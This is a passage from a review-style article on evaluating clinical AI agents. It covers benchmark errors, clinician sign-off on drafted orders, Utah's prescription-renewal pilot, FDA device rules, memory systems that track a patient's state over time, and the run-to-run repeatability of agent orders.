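It based this on a high renin level, which often occurs in the primary form, and on sodium and potassium values near the edges of their normal ranges. But the results it had retrieved also included an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which is hard to reconcile with glands that can't make enough of it. Fludrocortisone can raise blood pressure and cause fluid overload, and this patient already had high blood pressure, with readings up to 164/86.

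Checking the drug against the diagnosis would probably have missed the error. The coded diagnosis in her record was "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", which could mean either form, and only the free-text notes specified the secondary form. Software could require the agent to quote the source for any diagnosis it uses to justify a new drug, and to search the notes for statements that contradict that diagnosis. A doctor would then see the 2019 diagnosis next to the recommendation.

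*PhysicianBench* also faults the agent for mentioning an urgent cardiology referral without ordering it. That criticism is less convincing, because the published part of the plan recommends the referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks.

### Decisions the agent cannot revisit

Hospital treatment usually involves a series of decisions, each made before the outcome is known. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns 3,509 real hospital admissions into such sequences. At each stage the agent questions four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the patient's history. It then commits to medicines, procedures or diagnoses, which it cannot change later.

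The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's decisions match those of the real doctors. An agent gets partial credit for choosing a drug closely related to the one the doctors chose, but none for starting a drug that the doctors stopped. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 0.31. It scored 0.51 on the stages that involve final diagnoses and only 0.17 on those that involve treatment. An agent that diagnoses well may therefore still be poor at choosing what to order.

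For medicines alone, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.10. It chose the right type of action, such as starting or stopping a drug, in 56% of cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing the right drug. But their figures suggest that GPT-5.4 loses roughly as many points by choosing the wrong type of action, because it automatically scores zero in those 44% of cases.

The scores also fell as the admission went on. GPT-5.4 scored 0.21 at the first treatment stage and less than 0.03 by the fourth, although its queries rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Most of the later queries were repeat requests for information it already had. Harder cases may explain some of the decline, since patients who need four rounds of treatment decisions are probably more difficult to treat than those who need one.

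A reasonable decision can still score low on ClinEnv. Two doctors may reasonably choose different antibiotics, but the test accepts only what one American hospital did. The test also doesn't simulate the consequences of mistakes. Each stage uses information from the real admission, so if the agent stops a necessary drug, the simulated patient continues as though the real doctors' treatment had gone ahead. ClinEnv therefore tests whether an agent can commit to a decision, but not whether it can notice a bad one and limit the damage.

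### Drafting an order for a clinician to sign

With results like these, the usual safeguard is to let the agent prepare an order and have a clinician decide whether to send it. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, place this at the top of a four-level scale:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explains general medical facts | What is an MRI scan? |
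| L1 | Extracts and summarises a patient's data | List the medicines in this discharge note |
| L2 | Recommends, but takes no action | Is an MRI scan appropriate for this patient? |
| L3 | Prepares actions under human supervision | Collect earlier results, draft an order and queue it for signature |

Sentara's tool for summarising patient histories is at L1, and an agent that drafts Maria Lopez's potassium order would be at L3. Ye and colleagues stress that each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it. For example, listing a patient's medications is an L1 task, but if an L3 agent leaves a drug off the list, it may draft an order for another drug that interacts with the missing one.

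In FHIR, a medication order has a status field, with values such as "draft" and "active", that can be used to separate the agent's role from the doctor's. The hospital can permit the agent's account to create only drafts, and the pharmacy's software can ignore any order that isn't active. When the doctor signs an order, her account changes its status to "active". The agent can't bypass her by writing a persuasive message, because the server enforces the permission.

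The doctor's signature should apply only to the exact order the doctor saw, just as the token in the trapped-ion laboratory applies to a single script. If the agent changes the dose afterwards, the order should return to draft. The draft should expire after a set time or when a new potassium result arrives. For urgent orders, the software needs to alert someone, since a very low potassium level can be dangerous while the draft waits in a queue.

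The doctor also needs enough information to check the order. For the potassium order, a useful screen would show the patient's name and date of birth, the result with its time, the dosing calculation and any potassium she is already taking. Clinicians may still miss a bad order, and a signature alone doesn't prove that anyone checked.

This safeguard is also weak against omissions, because a doctor can only review the orders that the agent drafted. Omitted orders were the main action failure of the two models that *PhysicianBench* examined closely. The queue should therefore also show which of the doctor's requests have no matching draft.

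Agents in *MedAgentBench* and *PhysicianBench* issue orders directly, without a clinician's signature, so the scores estimate how an agent would perform if nobody checked its work. To test the signature as a safeguard, researchers would need to measure how many wrong orders remain after a clinician's review and how long the review takes.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with less human review, in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot is part of a Utah programme that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI.

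The patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the software retrieves her prescription history. It asks about her health and medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could renew drugs in that class without prior approval.

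Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. A delay can also cause harm if someone runs out of blood pressure tablets. But a renewal is still a medical decision. Some blood pressure drugs, such as ACE inhibitors, can raise potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms, so a patient can answer every question truthfully and still need a blood test before her next supply.

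As evidence, Doctronic cited a comparison in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 496 of 500 urgent care cases (99.2%). The comparison measured agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes, and it covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

The review of 250 renewals is more relevant, but even if doctors found no mistakes in it, the true error rate could be about 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals.

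The American Medical Association objected to the plan at the launch. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and doctors.

The software goes beyond L3 on the scale by Ye and colleagues once it issues renewals without prior approval. It is closer to level 3 on the February Safe-SDL scale for laboratories, where a person is only on standby. A renewal service could also adopt the Safe-SDL scale's rule for incidents and, after a serious error, send every renewal in the affected drug class back to doctors until they find the cause.

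### What the FDA counts as a medical device

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
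- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA had previously expected such software to offer a choice. The guidance is the agency's interpretation of the law and isn't binding.

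A tool that suggests 30 milliequivalents of potassium to a doctor and shows her the result and the calculation could plausibly qualify for the exemption. If it showed only the dose, it would probably fail the fourth condition. Software that sends the order itself is harder to describe as supporting a professional's decision, even if it uses the same calculation.

Software that renews a prescription without a professional's review doesn't appear to fit the exemption either, because no professional receives the recommendation. How the FDA will treat it is still uncertain, because states regulate the practice of medicine and the agency can choose not to enforce its rules against a product. A hospital that wants to stay within the exemption has a practical reason to keep requiring a clinician's signature and to show the clinician enough evidence to disagree with the software.

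## Keeping track of a patient over time

An order that was right when a clinician signed it can be wrong three months later. An agent that follows a patient for that long needs a patient state, meaning the diagnoses, medicines, results and wishes it treats as current. It has to assemble this state from records that many people wrote at different times.

### Why old facts cause errors

Facts about a patient expire at very different rates. A potassium result may be out of date by the evening, while a severe peanut allergy usually lasts for years. The record normally shows when someone entered a fact, but often not when it stopped being true.

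Sources also disagree, and each is best for a different question. For medication, the chart shows what the doctor prescribed, the pharmacy's data show what the patient collected, and only the patient knows what she took.

Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one. A mistaken line such as "takes lisinopril daily" can end up in six notes by three doctors. An agent that counts these as six confirmations will trust the line far too much, because all six come from a single entry.

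Summaries leave things out. "In April the patient said she had stopped lisinopril because it made her dizzy" may become "not on lisinopril". The short version omits the date, the reason and the source, so a later reader can't tell whether a doctor agreed to the change.

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often outdated facts mislead existing systems. The test used 188 multiple-choice questions about the real hospital records of 91 patients, which covered 5.8 years on average. In seven of the eight systems tested, outdated information caused more than half of the errors. Invented facts caused between 3% and 12%.

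When asked for a patient's latest partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds. If that patient was on a blood thinner, the old number could lead an agent to recommend a lower dose when she needed the same dose or more.

### One drug over three visits

Suppose Ruth Adler takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. In January, her chart lists the drug as active. In April, she tells the agent that she stopped taking it because it made her dizzy. In July, the prescription is due for renewal.

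What the agent does in July depends on how it handled the conflict in April:

| Rule | What the agent stores in April | What it does in July | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest statement wins | Ruth doesn't take lisinopril | Skips the renewal | She restarted the drug in May and now runs out |
| The chart wins | Ruth takes lisinopril | Sends the renewal | She takes it again and gets dizzy |
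| Keep both and flag the conflict | The prescription and her statement, each with its date and source | Holds the renewal and asks a clinician | Nobody answers before her tablets run out |

The first rule suits a shopping assistant, since a customer who says she has moved house is probably right. With Ruth, it makes the agent treat a remark as a medical fact, though she may have confused lisinopril with another tablet or stopped it only for a few days. Her chart also still lists the drug as active, so her doctor doesn't learn that her blood pressure is untreated.

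The second rule can cause harm even if Ruth ignores the renewal. Her doctor sees that her blood pressure is high although she appears to be taking 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day, concludes that the dose is too low and doubles it. If Ruth then follows the instructions, she goes from no lisinopril to 20 milligrams a day.

Under the third rule, the clinician can ask Ruth what she takes now, check when she last collected the drug and measure her blood pressure. The clinician might choose a different drug. That decision goes into the patient state with its own date and source, which resolves the conflict. The April statement stays in the history, because the next doctor needs to know that lisinopril made Ruth dizzy.

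Each flag needs a deadline and a person responsible for it, or it will go unread. The software also needs a safe default while it waits for a response. Withholding lisinopril for two days is usually harmless, but suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug may cause a seizure, so the hospital should choose the default for each type of drug in advance.

### Keeping the patient's account apart from the chart

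Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, built a system that follows the third rule up to the flag. They designed it for an agent that coaches people by text message, for example to walk more. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each message from the patient and adds, changes or deletes short dated memories, such as "stopped taking lisinopril due to dizziness".
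2. The official record stays in a separate stream that the agent can read but not change.
3. A reconciliation engine, which is another call to the model, compares each new or changed memory with the record. It labels the memory as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap in the record, or clinically irrelevant.
4. For a contradiction or a gap, the engine adds a severity, a safety warning if needed, and the codes of the record entries involved.

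The model's instructions are to give an old medication list less weight than a recent one, but to keep relying on an old allergy entry. When a simulated patient wrote that he had stopped lisinopril, the engine reported a high-severity contradiction and cited the active prescription.

For the test, Pugh and colleagues used 432 real text-message sessions between 26 patients and human coaches. They mixed in 243 invented sessions, each with a planned discrepancy, and paired every patient with a computer-generated health record. They first gave the engine correct memories, then the memories that the system had written itself:

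| | Correct memories | The system's own memories |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies detected | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Safety-critical discrepancies detected | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| Detected, with at least one correct record entry cited | 76.5% | 62.6% |

With its own memories, the system missed 20 of the 83 safety-critical discrepancies. In one of the missed cases, a patient with a recorded peanut allergy was considering a peanut butter bar and wrote that he wasn't allergic to anything major. The memory recorded only that he was thinking of having a snack, such as a protein bar, on his walks, so the engine had nothing to compare with the allergy.

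The system captured about 71% of the important events at least partly, but only 26% in full, and it captured fewer in longer conversations. The engine's own detection rate didn't fall with conversation length. A developer could therefore give the engine the patient's original message as well as the memory, though this would make the prompt longer. A newer model didn't solve the problem. When the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, detection with the system's own memories fell to 56.4%.

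On the real sessions, the engine reported about 187 gaps, roughly one for every two or three sessions. A manual review found that they reflected real clinical content, such as medication changes. Someone would still have to read them, and the severity ratings are too unreliable to sort them by urgency. The engine's rating exactly matched the reference severity in only 28.0% of the planned discrepancies, while picking one of the three levels at random would match a third of the time. A language model set the reference severities, and no clinician checked them.

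Since the health records were artificial, the test can't show how often real patients contradict their charts. The engine checks for conflicts only when a memory changes. If another clinic prescribed lisinopril to Ruth in June, the engine wouldn't compare the new prescription with her April statement. A hospital would need to run the engine after chart changes too.

### Recording when a fact was true

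MedCache, the memory system that Chan and colleagues developed, deals with expiry more directly. For each fact, it stores the value and unit, the source, the time of the event, the time the information became available, and the period in which the fact is valid. Write $[a_f, b_f)$ for the period in which fact $f$ is valid and $v_f$ for the time it became available. The patient state at time $t$ is then

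$$S(t) = \{\, f : v_f \le t \;\text{ and }\; a_f \le t < b_f \,\}$$

If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the laboratory releases the result at 9:00, the result describes the patient at 6:00, but the software's record of the patient's state at 8:00 doesn't include it. Leaving it out makes it possible to judge later whether a decision made at 8:00 was reasonable. When a new result arrives, the software keeps the old one as part of a trend but no longer presents it as the current value.

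When the team removed the validity step, accuracy on questions that compare several points in time fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. There were only 46 such questions, so the difference is ten answers. In another test, the team added up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 irrelevant facts to each record. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 70.8%, while the accuracy of a standard search over the record fell from 54.2% to 20.8%. All the scores in that test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it had very few questions.

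Overall, MedCache answered 93.6% of the 188 questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for the best existing system. The gap is four questions, and MedCache averaged 91.9% over three repeated runs, so the two are about equally accurate. MedCache's clearer advantage is that it reads about 8,700 tokens (pieces of words) per question instead of 31,500.

A selective memory can also lose facts that matter. On two other sets of questions about medical notes, MedCache scored 63.2% and 44.0%, while a model that received the full notes scored 75.2% and 82.3%. The agent should therefore be able to check the original notes when its stored facts don't answer a question.

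### A compact state for intensive care

The patient state can be much smaller if the agent has a narrow task. *Vital Trace* (Qu and Färber, 2026) reduces a patient in intensive care to five scores for instability in circulation, breathing, kidney function, metabolism and inflammation. The system updates these scores whenever a measurement changes in an important way, such as when blood pressure crosses a threshold. The first step selects which of a fixed set of human-written rules match the new readings. The second predicts the patient's risks, and the third checks that the prediction fits the rules and the current scores. The last step changes the scores, but only in ways that the selected rules allow.

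One patient's blood lactate rose from 3.3 to 4.4 mmol/L, which can be a sign that tissues lack oxygen. The rise triggered the rules for shock before the patient's blood pressure had fallen. The predicted risk peaked when the pressure later dropped. After treatment, a recovery rule lowered the scores, whereas a free-text summary might have kept the word "shock" for days.

Qu and Färber tested the system on 1,000 past intensive care stays from each of two databases. It had to predict whether patients would soon deteriorate or need help with breathing, kidney support or drugs to raise blood pressure. They measured AUROC, the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a case followed by the event than to one that isn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

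With the model Llama-3.3-70B, Vital Trace reached an AUROC of 0.834 on the first database, compared with 0.768 for several agents that exchanged free text and 0.614 for a single model. Its advantage over the free-text agents is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.739 to 0.935 for Vital Trace and 0.517 to 0.827 for the free-text agents). On the second database, Vital Trace reached only 0.637 and the free-text agents 0.535.

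The improvement in calibration is larger. The average gap between predicted risks and actual outcomes was 0.089 for Vital Trace and 0.274 for the free-text agents. Removing the patient state raised Vital Trace's gap to about 0.24, and removing any of the other three parts tested raised it by about as much. The parts seem to depend on each other, so this doesn't show that the five scores are especially important.

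Vital Trace works over hours and days, using numbers from monitors and laboratories. Its five scores can't represent Ruth's statement about lisinopril, so it can't replace the two streams. An agent that follows patients at home would also need a record of their medicines and wishes.

### How agents cope with long histories

*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's memory fills with conversations that aren't relevant to the question. It uses 20 artificial patients with long-term illnesses, each with about 100 conversations over a year. After every ten conversations, the agent answers questions about the history so far. A second version adds about 200 unrelated conversations per patient, some about general health topics and others about relatives, such as a father with high blood pressure.

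All 13 methods got worse on average with the extra conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them, all using GPT-5.1. The last two columns cover only questions about the patient's latest condition or how it had changed:

| Method | All question types | With unrelated conversations | Changes in condition | With unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations, no memory system | 51.6 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 65.8 |
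| Letta | 51.2 | 41.6 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| MemOS | 48.2 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| A-Mem | 44.8 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 42.2 | 40.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Mem0 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 53.5 | 60.0 |

Wang and colleagues call this decline memory saturation. The patient's own conversations are the same in both versions, so the comparison shows the effect of irrelevant material more than that of a long history itself. Five of the 13 methods also improved on questions about changes in condition, but there were only 195 such questions, so chance may explain the smaller gains.

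When the agent was wrong, it gave a definite answer in 60% to 92% of cases, depending on the memory system, instead of saying that it lacked the information. Several members of the team work at Ant Group, whose health assistant has tens of millions of active users. They report that its memory often misses relevant facts or retrieves too many, but give no figures for real users.

Simply separating each patient's records can prevent some of the confusion. When Chan and colleagues added other patients' documents to a set of questions about notes, the score of a model that read everything fell from 82.3% to 24.7%. When the software first removed those documents, the model scored 82.0%. A health assistant could likewise store the blood pressure of a user's father under the father's own profile, but it would first have to recognise whom each message is about.

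Other tests look at different parts of the problem:

- MediLongChat, which *MemoryART* uses to test a memory system, has artificial histories of 20 to 30 conversations each, with more than 100,000 tokens per history.
- *MedLoCoMo* (2026) builds conversations from the real hospital records of 100 patients. Questions that combined several admissions were consistently harder than those that needed evidence from one place, even for models that could read very long texts.
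- Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *FHIR-AgentEval*, gave agents 43 types of task involving appointments and genetic tests. Memory improved success on new tasks by 9.1%, mainly through fewer mistakes such as choosing the wrong tool. This seems to be memory of how to do the work, so the result says little about following a patient.

An agent also has to recognise when the history isn't enough to answer a question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The possible answers were yes, no, too little data, and medically ambiguous. If someone asked whether Ruth was taking lisinopril in June, "too little data" would be the right answer.

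The systems chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them answered too readily, giving definite answers to unanswerable questions more often than they withheld answers to answerable ones. Some correct answers relied on a forbidden shortcut, and excluding these lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Language models produced the reference answers and clinicians checked a sample of them, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models.

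In a 2025 study, Google tested a complete medical dialogue system, AMIE, against 21 primary care doctors in 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialists judged AMIE's plans to be at least as good as the doctors', without knowing which were which. Actors played the patients, so the study couldn't show whether anyone's health improved.

The evidence for the two-stream design, MedCache and Vital Trace also comes from replayed conversations and past records. A trial with real patients would have to follow them for months and count missed conflicts, unnecessary alerts and harm from wrong renewals.

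### When a record turns out to be wrong

An agent has to treat information that has become outdated differently from information that was wrong from the start. When a newer potassium result replaces an old one, decisions based on the old result may still have been right at the time. But if the old result came from someone else's blood, every decision based on it needs to be reviewed.

Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples in March, so Ruth's record wrongly shows poor kidney function. The agent writes "chronic kidney disease" in its summary. Her doctor lowers the dose of her diabetes drug, and a letter to her cardiologist repeats the diagnosis. In June, the laboratory finds the mistake and corrects the result, but the summary, the letter and the lower dose don't change.

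The summary may even bring the error back. At the next visit, the agent reads "chronic kidney disease" in its own notes and copies it into a new assessment, which is dated later than the correction. An agent told to rely on the newest entry would then use the false diagnosis.

To prevent this, the software has to store links from each fact to whatever the agent or a doctor derived from it. After a correction, it could then:

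1. Mark the March result as an error and exclude it from the patient state for the whole period.
2. Follow the links to every summary, letter and order that used the result, including summaries of summaries.
3. Write the summaries again from the corrected sources, because editing one sentence may leave conclusions that depended on it.
4. Send the doctor a list of the decisions involved, such as the lower dose.
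5. Notify anyone who received a copy, such as the cardiologist.

SagaLLM uses a similar graph to find the bookings that a cancelled hotel affects. FHIR also has some of the necessary parts, including a status for entries made in error and a format for recording where information came from. The links are useful only if the agent records them when it writes the summary, because reconstructing them in June would mean guessing which sentences came from the March result. Research agents that build on stored findings need the same links.

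The systems described here can do parts of this process. MedCache stores the source of each fact and refreshes its memory when the record changes, so it could drop the false result from the current state. However, its main tests use values that were replaced by newer ones, and they don't examine notes or decisions based on a mistaken value. The two-stream system links each conflict it finds to entries in the record, but it doesn't recheck old memories when the record changes. In Vital Trace, a false reading could raise the kidney score, and the score alone doesn't show which reading raised it. The system could recalculate the scores from the corrected reading onwards, although the model might answer differently the second time.

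The links matter more when an agent's earlier conclusions feed into its later ones. The system in *CHORAL* (2026) assesses a patient's outlook from patient-generated data and stores each assessment. When later data arrive, it compares the assessment with what happened and adds a reflection. The three most recent reflections go into the next assessment. This can reveal a poor prediction, but if a false fact caused the error, the system may attribute it to faulty reasoning and leave the fact in place.

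Ding and colleagues find the same gap in research on agent memory generally. Researchers have studied how to revise a stored fact, but not how to update everything derived from it. They could test whether an agent makes these updates by planting a false result early in a patient's history, correcting it several visits later, and counting how many summaries still contain the false result. They should also check whether the agent lists every decision that relied on that result.

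The software shouldn't reverse those decisions by itself. Ruth's doctor may have had a second reason to lower the dose, and her body has had three months to adjust to it. The old result also has to stay available to anyone who later asks why the doctor changed the dose. Keeping it can conflict with a patient's wish to have false information erased.

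## Whether the same task produces the same action

Repeatability is whether a system does the same thing when given the same input again. Agents built on language models usually aren't fully repeatable. Even with correct, current information about a patient, an agent can order one thing on the first attempt and something else on the second. A test that runs each task only once can't detect this.

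### How identical inputs lead to different actions

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the software picks that token with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose an agent is writing a potassium order and gives "tablet" a probability of 60% and "infusion" 40%. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, it writes "infusion" in about 36% of runs. At 0.05, it does so in about 0.03% of runs. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "tablet".

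Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary because computers round their results. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01. A busy server processes several users' requests together, which can change the order of such additions. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the same prompt leads to "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

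*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation. A less compute-intensive correction in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

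A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and each action determines what the agent reads afterwards. If one run starts with the laboratory results and another with the doctors' notes, the second may find an old potassium value in the notes and never request the current one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 agent runs and found that repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

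*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions also make an agent's actions less consistent. "Replace her potassium" doesn't specify tablets or an infusion, so the agent may choose tablets on one run and an infusion on the next.

### Counting successes and disagreements

If an agent has a 0.90 chance of success in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is

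$$0.90^5 \approx 0.59$$

For a set of tasks, testers have to calculate the chance that the agent succeeds in every repeated run of each task, then average those chances. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine and always fails the tenth. Both average 90% in single runs, but the chance of succeeding in all five of five runs averages 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second agent is also easier to use safely, because a hospital can avoid giving it the tenth task.

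GPT-5.5 shows the same effect on *PhysicianBench*, where it completed 46.3% of tasks in single runs and 28% in all three runs. If it had a 46.3% chance of completing every task, it would have completed only about 10% in all three, so it must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Repeating a task a few times gives little information about how reliably an agent performs it. An agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, the usual 95% lower confidence limit.

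Success rates also don't show whether the agent took the same action each time. Pairwise disagreement measures this as the share of all pairs of runs in which the actions differ. Suppose five runs produce the orders A, A, A, B and C. They form ten pairs, and only the three pairs of A with A agree, so the disagreement is 0.7.

Checking whether any runs differed is simpler than measuring pairwise disagreement, but the result depends on the number of runs. If an agent writes the usual order 90% of the time and a single alternative 10% of the time, the chance of seeing both is 41% in five runs and 65% in ten. The expected pairwise disagreement is 0.18 in both cases.

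Before counting, testers also have to decide which differences matter. Two orders for the same referral are equivalent if they differ only in the spelling of "orthopaedic", but not if they contain different procedure codes.

### Fifty clinical tasks, five runs each

*Same Patient, Different Order*, published by Bellibatlu and colleagues in September 2026, applied such measures to clinical orders. It used 50 tasks from *MedAgentBench*, the test whose software confirms orders without placing them. All 50 came from the five types of task that can involve writing to the record.

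Two open models, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), attempted each task five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The team used versions compressed to four bits per parameter, which fit on one consumer graphics card.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
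| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different server addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied on all 43 tasks for which it ordered anything. On 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent declared itself finished. Some of those runs may have been correct, because three of the five task types call for an order only under certain conditions, and the study doesn't separate missing orders from unnecessary ones.

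The clinical content differed on 28 tasks. Given a blood pressure of 118/77, Llama entered "118/77" under the code for the upper value in one run, 118 under the code for the lower value in another, and 77 under the lower-value code in a third. On a magnesium task, it prescribed one gram in one run and recorded an observation instead in another.

The benchmark's score did not reflect much of this variation, because all five runs failed on 22 of the 43 tasks even though the agent's orders differed between runs. A failed run might leave a patient untreated or give her the wrong dose, so a hospital would need to know which failures to expect.

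The study doesn't show that agents act differently from run to run on tasks they reliably pass. Only two tasks passed all five runs with different orders, and those orders differed only in the wording of a label. With Llama at the higher temperature, just 18% of all runs passed, so the results mainly describe how a weak agent fails.

Higher temperature seems to increase the variation, but the jump from 11 to 43 tasks overstates the effect because Llama also placed orders on more tasks. Among the 20 tasks with orders at both temperatures, ten varied only at 0.7 and none only at 0.05.

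Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that their rates may not apply elsewhere. They used two small, compressed models on one benchmark, and chose the first ten tasks of each type instead of a random sample. They also used the benchmark's original agent software, in which the model writes its own web requests. That step caused many of the errors, and the benchmark's second version removes it. They note that a frontier model might show none of this variation. Small models are still relevant to hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company.

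Compression doesn't fully explain the results. When the team repeated the higher-temperature Qwen runs with a less compressed version of the model, the ten tasks whose orders had varied before still varied. The orders no longer went to different addresses, but each of the ten tasks now had at least one run with no order.

### Repeated runs with stronger models

Larger models are also inconsistent, although researchers have mostly measured this outside medicine. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Their consistency score for a task with success rate $p$ is

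$$(2p - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it measures consistency separately from ability. All the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had low scores. The newest models didn't reliably do better on both sets of tasks.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order would matter for the laboratory agent that has to test an instrument before it thaws the last vial of an enzyme.

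In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial success and fail on 18% to 46% of the tasks. The team excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed test environment, so those failures don't account for the changes. The percentages include every task whose result changed at least once in five runs, so they would be higher with ten.

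It is unclear whether larger models are more repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) suggests that larger models are more repeatable. Its agents analysed artificial financial data and decided whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data disagreed in 12% of cases with the Opus model, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. All three runs on the same data agreed in 70% to 85% of cases with these models, but in only 45% or 15% with the smaller Qwen3-32B, depending on the data.

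Comparable measurements seem to be missing for clinical orders from frontier models. *PhysicianBench* and *FHIR-AgentEval* ran each task three times, but compared whether the agent succeeded, not what it ordered. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on clinical questions, but the models wrote answers rather than placing orders. Its published results are totals for each round, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

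### Repeated runs on robots and laboratory equipment

A physical robot can be given only approximately the same input twice. *CLIFT* (2026) points out that nobody can return a real scene to exactly the same state, and that small changes in lighting, object position or wear can make a task much harder.

*RoboDojo* (2026) reduces these differences by restoring saved object layouts before each trial. It tested three vision-language-action models in three rounds on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task in each round. The standard deviation of overall success rates between rounds was at most 1.3 percentage points, but for π0.5 on the task "store in safe" it was 23.1 points. With ten trials per round, this means two rounds had the same number of successes and the third differed by four.

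Neither figure is much evidence of whether the robot behaves consistently. For a task with a 50% success rate, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between rounds of ten trials. The overall rates are stable partly because failure is so common. The best result on the main leaderboard, from π0.5, was only 12.8%. *RoboDojo* also compares success rates between rounds, not the movements the robot made from the same starting layout.

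*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran each variant of a task only once per model because of limited time. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) used only one robot station for each task, so it can't show whether a second station would give the same results. More repetition is feasible, since a full round of 180 trials in *RoboDojo* took about 3.4 hours.

There is even less evidence on laboratory agents. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) tested whether a small local model could choose and order commands for a simulated microscope. The model passed between 12 and 15 of the 15 tests, depending on the run, and sometimes put steps in the wrong order. No published study appears to have given an agent the same experiment repeatedly on real instruments and compared its commands.

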